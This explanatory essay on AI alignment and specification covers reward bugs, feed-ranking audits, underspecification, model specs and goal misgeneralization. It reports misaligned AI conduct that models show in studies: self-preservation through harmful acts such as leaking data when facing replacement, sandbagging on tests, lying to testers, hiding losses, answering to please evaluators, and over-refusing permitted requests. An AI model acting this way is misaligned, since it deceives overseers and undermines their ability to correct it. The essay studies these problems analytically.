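Some evidence suggests that a model treats a written request as its standard while it works. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) studied a coding model as it carried out lists of two to four small programming tasks. They found 122 attention heads (components that draw information from earlier text) whose output indicated which task the model was about to start. When they copied that output from a Python program into a C++ program, the model usually carried out the same operation in C++. They propose that the model keeps re-reading the task in the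 prompt, comparing it with the code written so far, and doing what remains, rather than carrying the goal forward in its internal state. When they changed what these heads read halfway through a task, the model switched to a different one.

That makes the request look much like a requirement, at least for short coding jobs. It doesn't rule out other objectives that a model might have learned in training but that aren't in the prompt.

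People can also get a machine to do harm without explicitly asking for it. In two further studies of die rolls, about 95% of participants were honest when they reported the results themselves, about 75% when they had to give a machine explicit rules, and about 50% when they chose the data to train it on. When they only had to set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15% chose full accuracy, and Köbis and colleagues counted every other setting as cheating. Someone who turns the dial to profit sets an objective that the machine can meet by lying, even though they never told it to lie, and many developers are in the same position.

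### When a developer sets the objective

In 2019 a coding error at OpenAI produced an unusually clean example. Ziegler and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, were training a language model to continue passages from books in a positive and happy tone. People compared four possible continuations of a passage and picked the best. A second model, called a reward model, learned to predict their choices and gave each continuation a score, r. To keep the text natural, the training algorithm also applied a penalty for drifting away from the original language model. If D is the amount of drift and β the weight of the penalty, training should have maximised

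r − βD

Then a change to the code introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. Reversing the whole expression gives −r + βD, which rewards a model for drifting into gibberish. But the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, and two reversals cancel out. The algorithm was apparently maximising

−r − βD

so the model learned to write the worst-rated text that was still fluent English. The labellers had instructions to treat sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative, however cheerful it was. The model soon produced nothing but sexually explicit text, no matter how innocent the passage. The team was asleep at the time and discovered the problem only when training had finished. They suggested giving labellers something like Toyota's Andon cord, with which any worker can stop the production line.

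OpenAI's training code failed to do what the team wanted. Nobody had decided that the model should be offensive, so this was not a bad specification in the ordinary sense. The model did very well on the objective in the code, and its fluency made the result worse. The labellers' diligence also made it worse, because the more consistently they marked offensive text down, the more consistently the reversed reward favoured it.

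Ziegler and colleagues also had a milder problem that involved no bug. They trained a model to summarise texts, and it learned to copy whole sentences, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Labellers still preferred its summaries to human-written ones, in 96% and 84% of comparisons respectively. Labellers were instructed to penalise inaccuracy and repetition, but the instructions did not mention copying. The researchers acknowledged a mismatch between the quality they wanted and what the labellers had judged. This is much closer to Leveson's chemical plant, since everything worked but a constraint was missing.

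Faulty data can have a similar effect to the reversed sign. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports that training a modern reward model on 1,000 harmful preference pairs from one domain inverted its preferences in seven others.

The clearest examples come from systems whose owners deliberately chose the objective. Social media companies rank posts largely by engagement, or how likely a user is to reply, share, like or linger. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) audited the ranking algorithm of Twitter, now X, in February 2023. The researchers recruited 806 American users, whose browsers collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them. Because people who follow angry accounts will see angry tweets under any ranking, the researchers also collected the ten latest tweets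 from accounts each person followed, for comparison. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

The table shows the average difference between the engagement ranking and the chronological baseline in standard deviations (SD), which measure how much tweets in the baseline vary.

| Outcome | Difference (SD) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
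| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's opinion of their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such political tweets | −0.18 |

If the measure is bell-shaped, a difference of 0.24 SD would put the average tweet in the engagement ranking at about the 59th percentile of the baseline. This effect is modest, though the effect for anger in political tweets is large. The algorithm met its objective, since people spent more time on the platform with it in Twitter's own experiments, but users did not want the political tweets it picked.

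It is less certain whether this is harmful. Milli and colleagues measured reactions to single tweets at one point in time, and their participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users in general. They cite research on Facebook and Instagram that found ranking had no significant effect on political polarisation over up to three months. They also tried re-ranking the tweets by what users said they wanted to see. This reduced anger and partisanship, but mostly by removing tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common, so a better objective would probably still need constraints.

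The pattern has continued since Twitter became X. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh et al., 2026) compared the personal values of 715 American users with the values expressed in their feeds in autumn 2024. Posts from accounts that people followed tended to match their values, with an average rank correlation of 0.302. For the values that the algorithm promoted, the correlation was −0.150. A second study again found a negative correlation for Democrats, but a very slight positive one for Republicans. One likely reason for the mismatch is that people often reply to posts they disagree with, and X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. The researchers have not tested this explanation causally.

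The engineering analogy works well here. A company wrote down an objective, the system met it, and the side effects were things the objective left out. As at Warsaw, the remedy is to change the requirement, which the company can do if it is willing to accept what it would lose.

### When nobody chose the objective

A system can also acquire an objective that neither its users nor its developers wanted, as in the accountant's case, for instance by learning a goal that happened to match the intended one during training. Its requirements are still what people built it to do, and it violates them when the two goals conflict, which is a failure in Leveson's terms. The system can be called reliable only relative to its own objective, and then "reliable" just means consistent.

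As with the airliner, a low rate of visible errors does not guarantee that an AI system is safe. If the goal it acquired and the intended one call for the same actions in every test, the system will pass them all. Airbus could fix the airliner by rewriting a rule about weight on the landing gear, but engineers cannot correct an acquired goal this way, because nobody wrote it as a line of code.

### When does competence make things worse?

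People usually want an AI system to be more competent, but if its objective is harmful, competence makes the harm more likely. A simple model illustrates how these effects trade off, though its numbers do not estimate any real risk.

Let q be the probability that a system's objective is harmful, and c the probability that it succeeds at whatever it is trying to do. If it succeeds at something harmful, the harm is S. If it fails at something benign, the harm is s, which will usually be much smaller. The expected harm is then

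H = qcS + (1 − q)(1 − c)s

When c rises by a small amount, H changes at the rate

qS − (1 − q)s

which is positive when

q > s / (S + s)

Suppose that S is 1,000 and s is 1. The threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%.

| Probability of a harmful objective (q) | Expected harm at c = 0.5 | Expected harm at c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5.50 | 9.10 |
| 0.0001 | 0.55 | 0.19 |

Making the system more competent raises the expected harm by about two thirds if the chance of a harmful objective is 1%, but cuts it by about two thirds if the chance is one in 10,000. The threshold chance above which greater competence increases expected harm does not depend on c, so in this model no level of competence reverses the effect.

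The model omits the benefit of successful work, which is the reason people build these systems. If each benign success brings a benefit b, the threshold rises to (s + b)/(S + s + b). With b at 10, the threshold is about 1.1%, so making a system with a 1% chance of a harmful objective more competent slightly improves the expected outcome. The model also omits oversight. If people stopped a little over 90% of harmful attempts, greater competence would improve the expected outcome at q = 0.01 even without the benefit b, although a more competent system might be harder to catch.

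It also assumes that a system is equally good at harmful and benign tasks, that failed attempts at harm do no damage, and that improving a system's competence leaves q, S and s unchanged. None of these is obviously true. Training that makes a model better at its work could easily change its objective as well.

The meaning of q depends on the situation. For users' requests, q is roughly the share that are harmful and that the system accepts, which a company can estimate from its records. When the developer has set a bad objective, q is close to 1 for every task. For an objective that nobody chose, q mostly reflects uncertainty about what that objective is, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result suggests that watching the system behave well will not remove that uncertainty. A million copies of one model would share the same objective, so the harm would come all at once or not at all, even if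 the average harm were the same as with a million independent systems.

### Aligned or misaligned, safe or unsafe

A system can be aligned or misaligned, and safe or unsafe, which gives four combinations. In the table, "aligned" means aligned with the people who build or operate the system.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Aligned** | An assistant books the flight its user wanted | An obedient agent helps a criminal empty somebody's bank account |
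| **Misaligned** | A chatbot lies to its testers but cannot reach anyone else | A trading agent hides its losses from the bank that runs it |

An aligned system can be unsafe if the people it serves want to do harm. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that operators can deliberately misuse a very powerful AI system only if it is at least partly aligned with them. An aspiring dictator, for example, can't rely on a system that won't follow instructions. They think many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, but that techniques without this effect are possible in principle.

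An aligned system might also kill people by mistake. A much-disputed example is MCAS, a program on the Boeing 737 MAX that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated the nose was too high. According to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*, faulty data from a single sensor made MCAS force two aircraft into repeated dives from which the pilots could not recover. The crashes killed 346 people.

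MCAS was arguably aligned, because it did what its designers had built it to do with the information it had, and Christiano's definition of alignment allows for mistakes, including fatal ones. One objection is that the designers would not have wanted it to act on a broken sensor. But if alignment requires a system to do what people would have wanted in every circumstance, it means almost the same thing as safety, and the distinction is no longer useful. Another objection is that the sensor should count as part of the system, in which case part of the system plainly did not work as intended.

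MCAS is better evidence about requirements than about alignment. A program that compares a sensor reading with a limit has no motives, so saying it was "trying" to help is a figure of speech. MCAS does fit a pattern that Leveson describes in her column, in which software wrongly treats an aircraft as stalling and endangers it with the correction. Calling the program aligned does not excuse the people who designed it. The House Transportation Committee (2020) blamed the crashes on "faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers", a lack of openness by Boeing's management and poor oversight by the regulator.

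Aligning a system with morality would not guarantee safety either. A system that cared only about the total number of lives saved might kill a few patients to test a drug that would save thousands. Some people would call that the right decision, but nobody can be certain that the moral theory is correct or that the system has applied it properly, and deaths are irreversible. That is a good reason to put limiting serious harm ahead of following a moral theory when the two conflict.

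The chatbot that lies to its testers is safe only because of where it runs. If its developers connected it to the internet or made it more persuasive, it could become unsafe even if its objective stayed the same.

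## Written requirements and learned requirements

Engineers had written down the rule that delayed the thrust reversers in the Warsaw accident, so investigators could find it in the specification, trace it to the code that carried it out, and ask whether it was right. A chatbot that lies to its testers contains no such rule, and its developers may even have written a rule against lying.

The analogy between a bad specification and a harmful objective is weakest here. The requirements of conventional software are written down, even if incompletely. A trained model has a learned requirement, which is the standard of behaviour it has in effect acquired in training. People can only infer that standard from how the model behaves or from its internals.

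### From intention to learned behaviour

What people intend a model to do can differ from what they write down, what the training signal rewards, and what the network learns. The training signal is the data, rewards and ratings from which a model learns its behaviour. A requirement such as "do not mislead the user" can change at every step from intention to trained network.

People who want this presumably mean that what the model says should not lead users to believe false things. They also intend exceptions that few of them would think to list. For example, a model playing the murderer in a detective game should lie about where its character was at midnight.

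The written rule does not settle whether a model can mislead someone by leaving things out. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) describes a test request from an imaginary parent for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. An OpenAI model supplied a detailed one. When other models judged the answer against OpenAI's published rules, o3 passed it because it contained no scientific falsehoods, while Claude 4 Sonnet judged it inaccurate because it left out two well-established theories. Another request was for a paragraph assuring a company's board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud would definitely halve its IT costs. That might mislead the board but not the user, so a rule against misleading users would not cover it.

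Training changes the requirement again. A model is meant not to mislead people, but developers can only reward answers that an evaluator, either a person or another model, judges not to be misleading. If the evaluator misses a subtle falsehood, the false answer scores as well as an honest one.

Training adjusts the model's weights until its answers score well, but more than one standard of conduct would produce those answers. The model might learn to avoid creating false beliefs, to avoid false statements that an evaluator would catch, or just to avoid phrases that tended to score badly.

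| Step | Form the requirement takes | How people can examine it |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | Users should not come to believe false things because of the model | Ask the people concerned |
| Written rule | "Do not mislead the user" | Read it |
| Training signal | High scores for answers that evaluators judge not to be misleading | Inspect the data and the ratings |
| Learned requirement | Unknown, but perhaps "say nothing an evaluator would object to" | Infer it from behaviour or internals |

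In conventional software, too, the written requirements can differ from what people intended, and the code can differ from the requirements. OpenAI's reversed sign, which made the training signal differ from what the team intended, was an ordinary bug in code that people could read. Handwritten programs have no close counterpart to the gap between the training signal and what the network learns.

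### Objectives that training cannot tell apart

That gap would remain even if developers wrote perfect rules and gave perfect feedback. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define the problem precisely and call it goal-environment ambiguity. Let S be the set of conditions that occur in training, U the objective that the developers reward, and Ũ some other objective. The training environment is ambiguous between U and Ũ if

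Opt(U, σ) = Opt(Ũ, σ) for every condition σ in S

where Opt(U, σ) is the set of policies that do best on U under condition σ. A system that pursues Ũ can then earn exactly the same reward in training as one that pursues U. The ambiguity is harmless if the two objectives also agree everywhere else. It matters when, under some condition outside S, every policy that does best on Ũ does very badly on U.

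Suppose an assistant looks at photographs and service histories of used cars and tells buyers whether each car has been in a crash. In training, an evaluator reads the service history and marks each answer right or wrong. The developers want the assistant to tell buyers the truth, but it might instead learn to tell them what the evaluator would conclude.

| Type of car | In training? | Answer if the goal is the truth | Answer if the goal is to match the evaluator |
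|---|---|---|---|
| No crash | Yes | "No crash" | "No crash" |
| Crash recorded in the service history | Yes | "Crash" | "Crash" |
| Unrecorded crash, visible only as a slight mismatch in the paint | No | "Crash" | "No crash" |

If each of three types of car has two possible answers, there are 2³ = 8 possible policies. Training fixes the answers for two types, so two of the eight policies get every training case right. In general, if there are n types of case and training covers m of them, 2^(n−m) policies get every training case right. With 30 types and 20 covered, that is 1,024 policies, only one of which is right every time. The count does not measure how likely each policy is, since training is not a random draw from them and many of them would be bizarre.

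Adding the third type of car to the training data would reward the true answer only if the evaluator knew it. An evaluator who saw only the service history would mark "crash" as wrong, so the model could get full marks only by matching the evaluator.

Friedl and colleagues prove general versions of both results. They call a system honest if it gives the answer it considers most probable. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that a system can learn to predict, every system that does as well as possible on the training objective will give the evaluator's answers instead of honest ones. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a system that imitates the evaluator.

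The second theorem shows only that this may happen. It assumes that the training procedure does not favour any one of several equally capable systems, whereas in practice networks learn some solutions more easily than others. It also covers only feedback that depends on behaviour, so it does not rule out methods that examine a model's internals. The theorem therefore shows that good feedback alone cannot guarantee honesty, but it does not show that honest models are unlikely. Training has led to the wrong goal in some experiments, and how often this happens is an empirical question.

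### Identical training, different behaviour

Machine-learning researchers had already found a related problem in much simpler systems. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified if it could produce many different models that do equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. They showed that these models can behave very differently on other kinds of data, even though developers usually treat them as interchangeable.

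Researchers trained an image classifier 50 times with the same data and code, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the random choices made in training. On ordinary test photographs, the 50 models averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A model's score on the ordinary photographs did little to predict its score on the pixelated ones. Pairs of models disagreed on about 16% of the ordinary photographs, but on about 51% of the pictures in a separate collection of objects in unusual settings and positions.

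The team found the same thing in a system that doctors might use. Ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease differed only in their random starting point for the last stage of training. Their performance varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test. Two models had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one. Only 287 images came from the new camera type, but a statistical test suggested that the small sample did not explain the extra variation.

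D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with an older explanation for such failures, that the training data reward the wrong thing. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks did predict cancer in the training data, so one would expect every model trained on those data to have the same fault. Here the training signal differs from what the designers intended. When identically trained models have different faults, the training signal is compatible with more than one behavior, and chance determines which one each model learns.

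More data reduces the problem but has not removed it. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech-recognition model six times on 460 hours of recorded audiobooks, again changing only the seed. On other audiobook recordings, the six versions' error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, another speech collection, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the version that scored best on audiobooks had the highest error rate. In a third dataset, the error rate for Black speakers varied by 4.68 points. All six versions started from the same weights, so the order of the training recordings was probably the main cause. Training on 960 hours of more varied speech reduced the seed's effect on most measures of fairness between groups but did not eliminate it.

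These experiments concern skill and fairness rather than goals. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to goals in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They trained two copies of a small language model on different documents about how a model should behave. The first copy's documents attributed a preference for certain cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie, to a general liking for affordable things. The second copy's documents attributed the same preference to a liking for American culture. They then trained both copies on the same conversations, which expressed only the cheese preferences. Afterwards, the first copy favoured cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

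The cheese conversations were equally consistent with both values, so which value each copy learned depended on what it had read beforehand. The example is artificial, but it shows that two models can learn different values from identical demonstrations, and that developers can sometimes influence which value a model learns.

### Verification and validation

Developers can partly verify a model by comparing its answers with a written rule, and partly validate it by debating whether the rule is a good one. But even if the rule is good and the answers they checked comply with it, the model may not have learned the rule.

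If the car assistant passes every test on the two familiar types of car, its testers know that it behaves correctly in those cases. Each new type of test rules out only the objectives that would have led to a different answer. A failed test shows that the model has violated the written rule, but not what standard the model is following or where else that standard will cause trouble.

Running the same test many times does not solve this. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) gave coding models programming tasks with vague descriptions. On one benchmark, 50% to 73% of the vague tasks led to programs whose behaviour was indistinguishable across all ten attempts. The models had settled on one reading of the task, and nothing in their output indicated that there were others. The vagueness was in the request and not in the training data, but the result suggests that consistent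 behaviour should not be treated as evidence that a requirement was clear.

Unlike a brake, a model may also recognise a test and underperform on purpose. The Singapore Consensus raises this problem, known as sandbagging. Looking inside the model might eventually help. Sen Sharma and colleagues found components that track which programming task a model is about to start, but a short list of tasks in a prompt is much simpler than a standard of honesty. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue that testing alone never justifies confidence in a critical system. They say engineers can justify confidence in traditional software because they know exactly how it works, whereas correctness is hard even to specify for a general-purpose AI agent. They consider the alignment of opaque models intractable and would rather have engineers check the models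 from outside.

### What safety standards do about missing specifications

Functional safety is the branch of safety engineering that deals with control systems that must work correctly to keep people from harm, such as the automatic stop on an industrial press. Its standards have long relied on someone being able to write down what the system must do. The most general guidance on using AI in such systems is TR 5469, a technical report by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. The Bureau of Indian Standards (2024) adopted the report's text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems*.

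According to TR 5469, the choice of training data and the formula that scores the model's errors take the place of a formal specification in machine learning. Engineers therefore have no individual statements to trace to individual aspects of behaviour. A vague specification can also undermine the definition of a tolerable level of safety, because what counts as a safety function depends on the specification.

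In conventional software, engineers usually design a separate safeguard for each risk and test each one on its own. When they train a model on data meant to counter a particular risk, they cannot isolate the effect of that data, and data they add later for another risk may weaken that effect. Testing a trained model is also less efficient. A conventional program's structure roughly matches that of the problem it solves, which helps engineers decide what to test, but most trained models lack this correspondence.

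The remedy that TR 5469 proposes is to begin with the hazards. Engineers list the ways in which the system could cause harm and then check the data against the list:

- Do the data include every scenario that matters for safety?
- Do the test data cover all reasonable variations of the situations that cause each risk?
- Are there enough test data, and are they diverse enough, to cover the states the system could be in?
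- Do the results stay the same under variations that a person would consider unimportant?

For a car that has to stop for pedestrians, the list might include people in dark clothes, people pushing bicycles and children half hidden by parked vans. Such a list restores part of the written requirement, but applies it to the data instead of the model's behaviour. TR 5469 acknowledges that a well-designed data set does not guarantee that training will produce the intended behaviour. The method should work best where people can list most of the hazards, as they can for a braking system, but nobody has a comparable list for an assistant that will discuss anything.

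The car industry has two more specific documents. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), known as ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, and it lists "insufficiencies of specification" as one of their causes. It would cover a car with the Warsaw kind of fault. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, deals with unsafe behaviour caused by AI components, mainly those built with machine learning. A draft had sections on deriving safety requirements and on the training data. Both documents apply to mass-produced road vehicles, so neither covers chatbots or office agents.

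All three documents are in force, but more detailed or revised texts are being prepared. The 2024 edition of ISO/IEC TR 5469 is still current, and a follow-up in several parts, TS 22440, is in preparation. The German standards body DIN describes the first part as a set of requirements for use alongside existing functional-safety standards. The comment period on a draft of the third part, which contains examples, closed in April 2026. ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 are due for revision. Work on a new draft of ISO 21448 began in July 2026, and ISO has registered a new ISO 8800 series that will separate general requirements for AI safety from more detailed ones for particular methods.

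### Written rules for language models

Developers of language models have gone back to writing requirements down. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude both describe how the companies' models should behave. Li, Wichers and colleagues attribute some of the differences between the two documents to different views of what will work. One view is that clear rules make behaviour predictable, and the other is that a model that understands the reasons for a rule can work out what to do when no rule covers the situation.

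Engineers turn the rules for a braking system into code that applies them directly. A company uses its written behavioural rules for an AI model to produce training examples and judge the model's answers, so the rules shape the training signal but do not control the model directly. It is therefore worth checking both whether the rules are consistent and whether models follow them.

Zhang and colleagues looked for inconsistencies on a large scale. They started from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as diplomatic cooperation, and drew 150,000 random pairs. For each pair, a language model wrote a request that forced a choice between the two values, along with versions in which the user already leaned one way. This produced more than 410,000 usable requests. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered them, and another model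 scored how far each answer favoured each value, from 0 for extreme opposition to 6 for extreme support. If s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the models' scores on the two values, their disagreement about a request is

D = max(s₁, s₂)

In a diverse subset of 300,000 requests, at least two models disagreed significantly on more than 220,000, and most of the models diverged substantially on more than 70,000.

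The researchers suspected that disagreement indicated problems in the rules. To check, they had three models judge answers from five OpenAI models against the Model Spec, then the only detailed public document of its kind. They paid particular attention to requests that all five models failed, because if five different answers all break the rules, there may be no answer that satisfies them.

| Sample of 1,000 requests | At least one model failed | All five failed |
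|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

Among requests with the highest disagreement, the five models failed together 9.7% of the time, against 0.7% where disagreement was lowest. Some of these cases involved conflicts within the Model Spec. Under the Model Spec, models were supposed to assume that users had good intentions and also to avoid providing dangerous information, but it did not list every kind of information that counted as dangerous. If a user asked for something risky that also had legitimate research uses, a model would break one of these principles whether it answered or refused.

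The judges often disagreed as well. Any two judges gave the same verdict between 68% and 77% of the time. Their overall agreement was 0.42, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Zhang and colleagues examined the disagreements and attributed most of them to different readings of the rules, not to carelessness. Verification is usually the more mechanical half of the job, but it required interpretation too.

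The percentages do not estimate how often the rules conflict in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the requests to cause conflict. Failure by all five models also does not prove that the text is at fault, since models from one company could share a flaw from their training. One of the study's examples fits a shared training flaw better than a fault in the text. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues considered this a violation, because the Model Spec included an instruction to present views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion and a similar example in which a model helps a tobacco company without moralising. If their reading is right, the models had all learned a stricter rule than the written one. The study and the version of the Model Spec it used date from 2025, so later versions may have resolved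 particular conflicts.

Some evidence, including the cheese experiment, suggests that better documents lead to better behaviour. Li, Wichers and colleagues also tested models acting as a company's email agent. The agent discovers that it may be replaced and has a chance to prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking data. Training on documents about a set of principles, followed by examples of good conduct in simple conversations, cut the rate of harmful behaviour from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Training on examples with written reasoning, but without the documents, reduced the rates only to 48% and 14%. With far more examples, this second method matched the first on one of the models.

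They also compared ways of writing the rules. Models trained on five bare rules sometimes reinterpreted their own safety policies to justify doing harm. One model did this in 20% of cases. The rate fell to 12% when the researchers made the rules more detailed, and to 2% when they added reasons instead of extra detail. Conventional specifications never had to explain rules to the system itself, because engineers have little need to persuade a braking computer that a rule is sensible.

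### A difference of degree?

Requirements for conventional software are also often incomplete and tacit, as Prokop and Lutz found in aerospace. Tests don't fully determine a conventional program either, since many different programs would pass any finite set of tests. One could conclude that trained models have the same problem to a greater degree.

That seems right for the gap between intention and text. Assuming good intentions conflicts with withholding dangerous information, much as preventing reverse thrust in flight conflicted with allowing it on the runway at Warsaw. In both cases, people wrote a rule with one hazard in mind, overlooked a situation where it caused another problem, and can rewrite it.

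The gap between the training signal and the learned requirement is harder to fit into this picture, because a fix is harder to check. Airbus could change the condition for reverse thrust, read the new version and check that the rest of the logic was unchanged. A developer who finds that a model misleads users about car crashes can add examples of unrecorded crashes to the training data. The model may then learn to be truthful in general or only about paint, and the developer has to run more tests to find out which. The new examples may also have changed the model's behaviour on unrelated subjects.

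This contrast has exceptions. Some conventional programs are so large and old that no one fully understands them, and changing one line can break a distant part of the program. Better tools for examining networks might also make learned requirements easier to read. The difference could therefore be one of degree, but it is large with current methods.

A trained model is more like an employee than a program in that nobody can read its standards directly. An employer has to rely on a handbook, some training and observation. This works partly because people share a lot of background knowledge that nobody has to write down. A new salesman told "don't mislead the customers" will understand without asking that he may still act in a play. Language models have presumably absorbed much of the same background from human writing, which may be why short written rules work on them as well as they do.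 But developers have only a few years' experience of how models interpret such rules, while employers have a lifetime's experience of how people do.

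## Competent pursuit of an unintended goal

An AI system that has learned the wrong standard may lose its skill when conditions change, or it may keep its skill and put it to the wrong use, as in goal misgeneralization. The second failure can take much longer to notice. Similarly, an employer soon finds out if a new salesman can't sell, but can take much longer to find out that a skilled one is promising customers things the company does not offer.

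### Loss of skill and change of goal

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, start by defining capability and goals in terms of behaviour. A model is capable of a task in some setting if a little tuning, such as a better prompt or a small amount of extra training, would make it do the task well there. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it does well at that goal without any tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model trained on correct feedback enters a new setting and three things are true:

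- The model has the capabilities that the intended goal requires.
- Its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal.
- Its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

The definition does not require the model to want anything or to contain an internal representation of a goal. Shah and colleagues call their definition of capability provisional.

In one experiment, an agent in a simulated world full of obstacles earned rewards for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, which changed from game to game. During training, an expert bot often visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it lost skill and got stuck near the top of the map. When they instead replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent still avoided obstacles as well as ever, but it followed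 the bot and collected one penalty after another. The agent received its past rewards as an input, so it had the information it needed to stop following the bot.

Because the agent was good at navigating, following the wrong bot brought its total reward well below zero. An agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually have earned 0 or 1.

### Why one robustness score is not enough

Researchers used to describe this distinction as capability robustness, meaning that a system's skills carry over to new conditions, versus objective robustness, meaning that its goal does. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) traces the explicit distinction to work from 2019. An early version of the paper used the term "objective robustness failure".

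A typical robustness test measures how much of a system's score survives a change in conditions. Suppose an agent in a video game has learned to fetch a coin, and a tester moves the coin to a new place:

| Skill | Goal | What the agent does | Gets the coin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survives | Survives | Finds the coin | Yes |
| Survives | Changes | Runs past the coin to the end of the level | No |
| Lost | Survives | Heads for the coin and falls into a pit | No |
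| Lost | Changes | Wanders about and gets stuck | No |

The last three agents get the same result on a test that counts coins, though they need different remedies. More practice at jumping would help the agent that fell into the pit, but it would only make the agent that ran past the coin reach the wrong place more often. A test that counted completed levels would be worse, because it would rate that agent as perfectly robust.

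### The coin experiment

Langosco and colleagues ran this experiment in CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. Touching the coin ends the level and earns 10 points, the only reward in the game. The team trained agents on 100,000 randomly generated levels, always with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random reachable place.

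The agents still got through the levels competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The training levels varied enough to teach them to handle obstacles, but the coin's position never changed, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward.

The researchers measured the two kinds of failure separately. For capability failures, they measured how often the agent died or got stuck on the training levels. For goal misgeneralization, they measured how often it reached the end of a test level without the coin. An agent that ignores coins will still bump into some of them, so the researchers also worked out how often an agent would hit an invisible coin by accident. Even agents that had only seen coins at the end of a level missed somewhat fewer than this baseline predicts, so they may have been slightly attracted to the coin. Placing the coin randomly in just 2%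 of the training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization.

Instead of learning to go right, the agents might have learned to head for the wall at the end. To test this, the researchers made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept going right.

The same network contained a critic, which estimates future reward and guides the training of the component that chooses moves. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was touching the wall, and the presence of a coin there made no noticeable difference. The two components had therefore learned different wrong standards from the same correct rewards.

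In another experiment, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When the researchers then offered it a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in its training had indicated whether colour or shape mattered.

### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal way to distinguish a changed goal from lost skill. It compares two explanations of a path τ that a system takes through its environment. On one explanation the system is an agent, which acts to achieve some reward R. On the other it is a device, d, which follows a fixed rule for responding to what is in front of it. Each explanation gets a probability, averaged over all the possible rewards or rules:

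p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d)

where η is the probability that the observer gives each reward or rule beforehand. A system shows goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward in the new conditions and p_agent is larger than p_device on average. If it earns little reward and the device explanation fits better, it has probably lost its skill.

They tested the method on a grid of 20 by 20 squares, using paths that they had constructed to represent each case:

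| Path | Probability that it came from an agent |
|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 0.9999 |
| Moves at random from an unfamiliar starting point | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 0.9999 |

The method classified all four correctly, but these were easy cases. The researchers did not apply it to the CoinRun agents. They say that it is generally hard to choose sensible prior probabilities for a system's possible goals, and the calculation soon becomes impractical in large environments. Nobody could use the method in this form to find out what a language model is trying to do.

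### A language model that asked too many questions

Shah and colleagues found a harmless example in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They gave it a prompt with ten worked examples in which a computer asks the user for the values of the unknowns in an expression such as x + y − 3, then evaluates it. Every example had exactly two unknowns. Gopher correctly handled expressions with one or three unknowns, but when the researchers asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" After they gave it the value of 6, it correctly answered 8.

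Gopher could do the sum, and its prompt told it to give the answer when it knew all the values. But it behaved as if its task were to ask at least one question first. The examples fit both that task and the intended one.

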